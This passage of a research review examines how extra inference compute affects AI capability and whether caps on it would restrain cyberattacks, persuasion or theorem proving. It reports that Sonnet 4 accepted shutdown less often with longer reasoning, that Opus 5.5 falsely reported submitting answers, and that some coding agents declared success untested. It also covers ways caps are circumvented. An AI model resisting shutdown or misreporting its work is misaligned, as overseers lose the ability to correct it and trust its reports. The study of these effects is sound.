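The human figure may well be too low. It leaves out most of the time contributors spent on general thinking, as well as the work behind published ideas they borrowed. It also excludes their spending on GPUs, though the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

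An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget may not beat a person on a $10,000 budget, even if it is run ten times. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run. People can reach higher branches, so they keep finding apples at a steady rate. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation, since they mostly adjusted numerical settings, while human contributors more often changed the design of the network or the software around it.

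Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so about $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 budget went to inference. A more economical harness would have made each gain cheaper, but METR doubts that it would have raised the largest speedup the agents found. The agents don't seem to have stopped for lack of tokens.

METR thinks agents' returns diminish faster than people's on most tasks today, but newer models may already have changed the comparison. The Decoder notes that the tests left out Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 spends less effort on dead ends and checks its work more reliably. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported fast progress in the abilities needed for AI research. If an agent's returns stopped diminishing faster than a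 person's, the two curves might never cross, and it would be worth giving the agent a larger budget even for the longest projects.

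## When does more reasoning make answers worse?

Several models from 2025 became less accurate when they reasoned for longer on simple questions padded with irrelevant details, predictions from weak clues, and logic puzzles. On related tests, most of the newest models improve with extra reasoning or score about the same. A cap on reasoning can raise a score only by stopping attempts that would otherwise have got worse. A cap is most likely to help on factual questions and some multiple-choice science questions.

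### Tasks designed to expose a decline

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to make answers worse. They tested nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using either phrases such as "think harder" with a token budget or the built-in effort settings of OpenAI's models. In the second, they didn't mention length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table covers the three models they discuss in most detail.

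| Task | Less accurate when asked to reason longer | Less accurate in their longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant statistics | Opus 4 | Opus 4, R1, o3 (slightly) |
| Counting, with irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 | Opus 4 |
| Predicting students' grades without examples | Opus 4, R1 | none clearly |
| Logic puzzles | R1 | Opus 4, R1, o3 |

The counting questions are trivial. The model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. Opus 4 answered almost all of these questions correctly without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of them with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. In their written reasoning, models tried to use every number in the question, sometimes after they had already considered the simple answer.

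OpenAI's models were less affected by these distractions, but a familiar framing could mislead them. One question resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are, and the answer is one. On such questions, o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distractors, probably because these made the familiar puzzle harder to recognise.

In the grades task, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time is by far the best predictor. Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, while Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models examples of other students' habits and grades largely removed the problem.

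The logic puzzles give clues about several people and their attributes, and the model must work out who has what. All nine models were less accurate in their longer answers, where they often tested every possible arrangement and reconsidered deductions that were already correct. When asked to reason longer, o3 improved only on the largest puzzles. These were also the only puzzles without irrelevant clues, so distraction may explain part of this failure too.

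Gema and colleagues had to build or select tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because standard arithmetic tests showed no decline. They also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety, and most results were flat or noisy. The clearest change was in Sonnet 4. With longer reasoning, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. These are questionnaire answers, and Sonnet 4's answers often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real.

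### Forced and permitted reasoning

Asking a model to reason for longer and allowing it to do so are different experiments. If a model would have stopped after 500 tokens, asking for 4,000 makes it keep reasoning, perhaps by trying to use irrelevant numbers in the question. Raising a cap from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 doesn't change its answer, because it still stops after 500.

Raising the limit on reasoning length changes only the attempts that would have reached the old limit. Suppose 10% of attempts reach it, and 40% of those would have been right when cut off, but only 30% are right after continuing. The higher limit then lowers the overall score by one percentage point. To measure this effect, researchers therefore have to let the model stop on its own and vary only the limit. The main complication is that a model may plan its work differently if it is told the limit.

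Ranking answers by length when the model decides how much to write doesn't measure this either, because models tend to write more when they are struggling, as in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison. If a model misreads a question and then struggles for 4,000 tokens, cutting it off at 1,000 wouldn't undo the misreading. Comparing answers to different questions is even less reliable. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) points out that wrong answers are probably longer partly because the questions are harder.

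Reasoning length can help a system choose between answers. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the answer with the longest reasoning was on average 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate than one picked at random, depending on the model. On mathematics, the answer with the shortest reasoning was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random pick. But a system has to start several attempts at a question before it can compare their lengths.

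### Cutting the same reasoning short

A more direct test is to cut off one piece of reasoning at many points and see what the model would answer at each. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six open models on competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems. Each model first reasoned until it stopped on its own or reached 32,768 tokens. The researchers then cut off that reasoning at points about 256 tokens apart and sampled 16 answers at each point.

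On average, final accuracy was 9.0 percentage points below the highest accuracy measured along the way. The drop was 1.8 points on the MATH benchmark, 4.9 on the AIME, 12.4 on programming and 17.0 on GPQA Diamond. These figures overstate the harm, because the best of many noisy measurements is nearly always too high. If a model's true chance of being right stayed at 50% throughout, the best of 32 measurements would still look about 25 percentage points better than the last. The drop also can't be negative, because the final measurement is one of those compared.

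With full reasoning, the models averaged 72% accuracy. Capping reasoning at the ideal length for each question, chosen with the results already known, would have raised this to about 76%. A single cap for all questions could do no better. Stopping each attempt at its own best point would have given 81%, but no system can identify these points in advance. The three published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of the ideal.

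Early reasoning steps improved the answer more often than they damaged it, while most later steps didn't change it. With an ideal token limit for each question, the models could have matched their full accuracy using no more than 35% of the tokens.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy follows an inverted U as the number of reasoning steps grows. With too few steps, each step is too hard. With too many, there are more chances to make a mistake. In the simplest version of their model,

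accuracy = [(1 − s)(1 − e/N)]^N,

where N is the number of steps, s is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, and e is the chance of a calculation error if the model does everything in one step. The table uses the invented values s = 1% and e = 90%.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 30% | 36% | 33% | 15% |

A more capable model has a smaller e, so it does best with fewer steps. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they sampled 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard MATH questions. The best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and 4 steps for one with 72 billion.

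The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as just another way of dividing up the work, but a model that finds its errors can benefit from steps that the formula counts as extra risk. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the errors to limits on the model's attention (how it draws on earlier text) rather than to the difficulty of each step.

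Training can teach a model to stop reasoning near the length where its accuracy peaks, so an inverted U doesn't mean that a cap would help. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to add up long sums using different numbers of steps. On sums with 24 additions, it was right 96% of the time with 5 steps and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then moved the model towards 5 steps. Training also removed a decline in models that answer questions about sound. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), the untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew. After training that rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 77%.

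*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni) also found that longer reasoning harmed small models' performance when their training hadn't covered the skills a task needed well enough. This could explain why longer reasoning makes one model worse at a task and another better.

### Agents that plan instead of acting

More reasoning can hurt an agent's performance when the agent reasons about what a command would do instead of running it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 models fixing software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Some agents kept planning and did little, some issued several commands that depended on one another without waiting for the results, and some gave up or declared success without testing anything. Another model rated each run from 0 to 10 for these habits, and models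 with higher ratings fixed fewer issues.

An agent can use many tokens without this kind of overthinking. With high reasoning effort, o1 repaired 29.1% of issues, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was lower (2.4 against 2.8). A token cap would also not help an agent that gives up too early. Letting o1 use its built-in format for calling tools helped much more than raising its reasoning effort, increasing its success rate to 47.7% and lowering its overthinking score to 1.1. This suggests that much of the problem was how the model was connected to its tools.

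### Do newer models still decline?

No one seems to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on models from late 2026. The nearest replication, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), also ranked five answers by length. Longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two others without distractors, but worse on all four when distractors were added. However, this method can't separate the harm done by long reasoning from the confusion that makes answers long.

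Tests that vary the effort setting avoid that problem, and they mostly show gains. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave agents a task with a trap much like the misleading clues in the grades task. The agent heats a sample, fits a simulator to the readings and reports each thermal property with a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. In the hard cases, the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, but can still fit the data closely. The table shows how often the ranges in these cases contained the true value.

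| Model | Default setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

The last three models are older or smaller, and the highest setting made no detectable difference to their overall scores. Two of the newer models did worse at their highest setting, but a token limit probably explains most of the drop. Opus 5.5 scored 97% at its second-highest setting and 93% at its highest, where some runs reached the limit of 600,000 input tokens without submitting an answer. In 16 of these runs, the model wrongly reported that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues doubled the limit for the affected runs, the score rose to 99%. Fable 5.2's estimates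 were somewhat less precise at its highest setting, but 60 of its 66 runs at that setting reached the limit.

Long deductions no longer show the 2025 pattern either. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Turning on low-effort reasoning raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and accuracy at medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to chain-length level 1,024. At level 2,048, high effort scored 94% on the original problems but only 65% on equivalent versions, so the model can still fail on long chains.

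On other tasks, extra effort changes little. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 93.6% and 94.6% at all four effort settings. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models to inspect images closely. GPT-5.5 improved from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost, while Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

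The declines that Gema and colleagues measured therefore describe models from 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones. Irrelevant details could still distract newer models, since none of these effort tests added them to an easy question.

### Where a cap might improve results

Factual questions answered without search are the best candidate for a cap on reasoning, because a cap could prevent some of the extra guesses that come with longer reasoning while losing few right answers. The cap would have to be very tight, though, since GPT-5 mini's extra errors appeared between about 300 and 3,300 tokens of reasoning.

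The evidence that more reasoning hurts is weaker for multiple-choice science questions. Scores fell most on GPQA Diamond in Guan and colleagues' tests of small open models, but the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested scored higher on GPQA at their highest reasoning effort. Questions about teaching principles might also benefit slightly from less reasoning, since one model scored about two points lower on a Chinese exam with thinking enabled.

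When an easy question is buried in irrelevant material, removing the material would be safer than limiting the reasoning. Asking for brevity can also help. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), asking large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 points on problems where they had done worse than small models. The gain would be smaller on other problems, because these were selected for the large models' poor performance. Asking for an answer with no reasoning at all lowered accuracy.

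There is little evidence that a cap on reasoning would improve performance on mathematics, long deductions or work by agents. Even for tasks where shorter reasoning is better, users can choose a low effort setting and keep the higher limit for other tasks.

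## What would a cap on inference compute restrain, and what would it leave untouched?

A cap on inference compute would restrain long autonomous projects the most. It would delay theorem proving and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, perhaps by a year or two. It would barely affect factual recall, short advice or persuasion. The cap would also weaken over time, because newer models do more with the same budget and the cost of a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. A limit set in dollars would probably become ineffective sooner than one set in tokens.

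### The bite of a cap

The bite of a cap is a model's score on a task without the cap minus its score under it. If S(b) is the score with a budget of b tokens, then a cap of c tokens has a bite of

S(b) − S(c)

for someone who would otherwise have spent b. It has no bite for anyone who would have spent less than c anyway.

The table uses results from earlier sections to estimate how much a cap of one million tokens per task would restrain different capabilities. The web research figure is a straight-line interpolation between the results at the lowest and highest budgets tested with Argus.

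| Task | Budget without the cap | Bite in points |
|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack | over 30 million | the whole capability |
| Hard web research (Argus) | 25.6 million | about 24 |
| Software (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) | 10 million | about 13 |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 10 million | about 12 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5 million | about 8 |
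| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 10 million | at most 0.3 |

The drop in success rate under a cap can overstate the protection it gives, because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a cap lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 50% to 5%. An attacker who can make 45 independent attempts under the cap, and can tell when one has worked, still has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent this, the cap would have to limit the total compute used across all attempts.

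### Dangerous knowledge and biology

Under almost any practical cap, a model could still recall dangerous facts. A model without search usually produces a stored fact within a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, or not at all, so a limit of one million tokens is hundreds of times too high to prevent recall. Developers can address this risk more directly by keeping such facts out of the training data or by training the model to refuse.

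There is little evidence on how much inference compute helps with biological work that needs analysis as well as recall. *PhageBench* (2026) tested whether models can interpret the raw genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Most models did better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, but some did worse, including Gemini 3 Flash when predicting a virus's host. The test compared only some reasoning with none, so a cap would probably have to rule out nearly all reasoning to remove the gain. OpenAI's o1 gained nothing from voting among repeated attempts at biology questions.

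These are short questions. Nobody seems to have published a capability curve for biology that goes up to millions of tokens, so we don't know how much a cap would restrain a long biological research project.

### Persuasion and advice

Models can change people's minds in very short conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had people chat with a model or watch a short campaign video in favour of giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition. The chats raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Across the whole experiment, the models wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, or roughly 800 tokens. Even if the model processes the earlier messages again at every turn, such a conversation uses only a few thousand tokens.

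A very tight limit on how much and how fast a model writes makes it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's political views more than champion debaters did. The study then restricted the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 51 words instead of 294 and a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. This reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10 on a 100-point scale, and eliminated its lead over debaters who had practised against it.

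The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 2,500 tokens per conversation and the restricted one about 430. A cap would therefore have to be in the hundreds or low thousands of tokens to have a similar effect, which would make the model useless for most other work. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. It also left the model's hidden reasoning unrestricted.

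Hidden reasoning may matter little for persuasion, though the evidence comes from models persuading other models. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) tested how well models could argue against correct answers to exam questions. Turning on the persuader's reasoning without showing it to the other model changed the success rate by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 points for three models. Showing the reasoning helped much more, but mainly because it made the message longer. In one test, success rose from 46.3% to 65.8% with the real reasoning and to 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length, though padding would probably impress people less.

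Thinking also has mixed effects on how well a model understands the people in a persuasive exchange. In *PerSo* (2026), it raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a smaller Qwen3.5 model's accuracy at identifying intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%.

A model can also use more compute by drafting several replies and sending the best one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, sampled at least 12 replies at every turn. A scoring model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models but an average of 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after pretraining, differed by 3.5 points.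 A cap on inference compute would not remove that difference.

The same study found that models persuaded best when told to provide facts and evidence, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, that instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Anyone can change the instructions with almost no extra compute.

A cap would leave short advice largely untouched, as it would persuasion and recall, because HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Professional reports improve more with extra inference compute, but a cap of one million tokens would still allow most of that improvement.

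### Long projects, vulnerabilities and proofs

A cap could keep a model from finishing long projects, because the work itself takes many tokens. Under a cap of one million tokens, a model might know how to do every step of The Last Ones, or of rebuilding a large program, and still run out before finishing.

A cap's effect on vulnerability discovery depends on whether it limits thinking before each action or compute over the whole run. *CT0* (2026) compared two large models with thinking switched off and with thinking at maximum effort, on 171 parts of 40 security challenges. One model went from 96 correct parts to 97, and the other stayed at 93. With thinking at maximum effort, the first model completed 17 whole challenges instead of 13, but each model made only one attempt per part, so this could be chance. These results suggest that limiting thinking before each action would do little.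 Limiting the whole run would do much more, since all ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's time horizons on security tasks give a rough idea of how much delay such a limit would cause. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, compared with 14 hours with 50 million. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings at 4.7 months each, so new models under the cap would match today's uncapped ones in about 13 months.

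The delay could well be longer. Doing 14 hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens allows about 180,000 tokens per hour of work, while AISI estimates that an hour-long task now takes millions. Capped models would have to use far fewer tokens for the same work to keep up the trend. Uncapped models would also improve, and probably faster, because newer models gain more from large budgets. The gap between capped and uncapped models could therefore grow even as the capped models become more dangerous.

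A cap would delay theorem proving in a similar way. In h1's tests, a newer model made up for a smaller budget. Judging by contest mathematics, the delay might last about two years. o1 needed 1,000 attempts per problem for its best AIME score, and about two years later GPT-5.6 Sol beat that score at low effort. Projects on the scale of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would be much harder to fit under a cap, and there is no good way to estimate how long a cap would delay them.

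### How a cap in tokens loses force

Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task. On the capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as models released a year earlier. A cap that allowed just enough tokens for a task at the end of that year would have allowed only about a quarter of the tokens needed at the start. On SWE-Bench Pro, the newest models needed only about a fifth fewer tokens, and some other benchmarks showed no clear reduction.

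Developers can also train the results of a long search into a model's weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest those better moves directly, and repeated the process with the improved network.

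After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Banning search during play would have lowered the program's rating by about 2,100 points but still left it at a professional level.

Ord cautions that nobody had yet seen a laboratory do this successfully with language models, and that it might work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. But training can already replace some repeated sampling, as it did for the small models that Yang and colleagues trained to recall facts. To prevent this substitution, a cap would also have to cover the inference compute that developers use during training.

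Software tools do computation that a token cap doesn't count. In the search for the origin of the NIST curve seeds, a model could use a few hundred tokens to write a program that tests 63 million starting times, and an ordinary computer would run it. The cap would limit how long the model could spend working out which generator to test, but not the search itself. A tool could also pass part of the work to a second model, whose tokens would count only if the cap covered them.

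Finally, a user can get around a per-session cap by splitting a task across sessions. Harnesses already replace old text with summaries, so a new session can begin with the summary and files from the last one. If a 30-million-token project ran as about 30 sessions and each read a 20,000-token summary, the extra reading would add only 600,000 tokens, or 2%. Sessions that share nothing would be much less useful, because each attempt at a long task needs enough tokens to make progress. A provider could instead cap tokens per customer, but a customer might have several accounts or use several providers. No provider counts tokens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

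### Why a cap in money weakens faster

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token. If a newer model needs half as many tokens as an older one, and each token costs a sixth as much, a spending cap allows 12 times as much of the same work, while a token cap allows twice as much. If the newer model saves no tokens, a token cap restrains the tasks the older model could already do as much as before. Either cap would still allow new abilities that need few tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that recent models had gained more in reach and reliability than in token efficiency, which suggests that a token cap would hold better than a spending cap.

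Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, estimates the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games at different dates. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a result that costs $10 today would cost about 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two years.

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), reports that costs fell 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. A regulator worried about a new capability would face the fast early decline.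 However, the benchmarks don't include long agent projects, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold per year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used advertised prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half per year. Excluding benchmarks flagged for leaked answers changed this estimate by two-thirds. Roodman's method is more relevant to a cap, because a user trying to stay under a spending limit would look for the cheapest model that can do the job.

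The table shows how long a money cap would keep a task out of reach at each rate, if the rate stayed constant.

| Yearly fall in cost | Task now costs 10 times the cap | Task now costs 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman, average) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, older results) | 18 months | 36 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 38 months | 76 months |

A $1 limit would stop AISI's 50-million-token security runs, which cost about $10 on average, but at the first of these rates their cost would fall below $1 in less than a year. In discussing evaluations, AISI also points out that more people can afford large budgets as the price per token falls.

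### Ord on inference and regulation

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Ord argues that inference scaling makes such thresholds less reliable. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, in which one order of magnitude of training compute replaces 1.4 of inference compute, it would perform like one trained with about 7 × 10²⁶.

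Raising inference compute by a factor of 100,000 would be expensive to do for every user of a model, but Ord points out that someone with only a few important tasks could afford it. A model could write trillions of tokens for a single question, as many as it was trained on, before inference made up much of the total compute. A cap that covered all of a person's sessions would prevent this concentrated use of compute, though Ord doesn't propose one.

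Ord's example of a dangerous task is finding the information needed to access chemical or biological weapons. If the task is mainly recall, the flat results on factual questions suggest extra inference compute would add little. The concern is more convincing if the task involves searching documents, planning, or solving a long series of problems. Ord says the tasks that gain most from inference compute have checkable answers, involve many steps, or take people a long time.

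Ord also accepts that methods of using more inference compute often plateau, and that the models trained with the most compute will probably remain the most capable. The report therefore recommends adjusting training thresholds rather than abandoning them. One option is a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. Another is to regulate models based on tests of what they can do with a lot of it.

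Ord also argues that reliance on inference will keep AI expensive, because every use costs money, and he expects this expense to slow the spread of powerful systems. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports Epoch AI's reply that the cost of inference falls 5- to 10-fold per year. If so, the expense would last only a year or two for any given capability. Zhu found that the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling as reasoning models used more tokens, which gives Ord some support. The two findings can both be true if users respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them. A cap on inference spending would prevent this at first, but it would allow more tokens every year as prices fell.

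### The case for a cap

The main argument for a cap is that it would restrict some of the most worrying uses while interfering little with ordinary ones. A limit of a few million tokens would stop a model from carrying out a long cyberattack on its own, but people could still ask for facts, advice and most kinds of writing. It would also slow down anyone who stole access to a model through its provider, since the provider could still enforce the limit.

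Even a delay of about a year could be useful, because software companies could use the most capable models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers could run the same search. The companies would need exemptions from the cap, since finding a vulnerability takes the same computation whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it. A cap could therefore work better if, instead of banning longer runs outright, it let providers allow them only for customers who had identified themselves and explained the project.

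### The case that caps give false assurance

A cap does nothing about persuasion or the recall of dangerous information, so a government that relied on one might neglect the protections those risks require. If someone steals a model's weights or its developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can remove the cap. Ord notes that inference is harder for governments to monitor than the biggest training runs because it doesn't need one large data centre.

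An honest test could also be misleading. A developer might evaluate a model with two million tokens, find that it can't complete a simulated attack, and conclude that the model is safe under a cap of two million. That conclusion could become wrong as soon as somebody improves the harness, splits the task across sessions, or trains the model to use fewer tokens. The developer would have had no warning, because it never tested what the model could do with 50 million.

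McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need to measure a model's capabilities at both small and large inference budgets. Results at small budgets indicate what people with few resources could do, and results at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do. For a model under a cap, results above the cap also give an early indication of what later models may do within it. Developers would therefore have to test well above the cap, and repeat the tests with each new model, to know how much protection the cap still provided.
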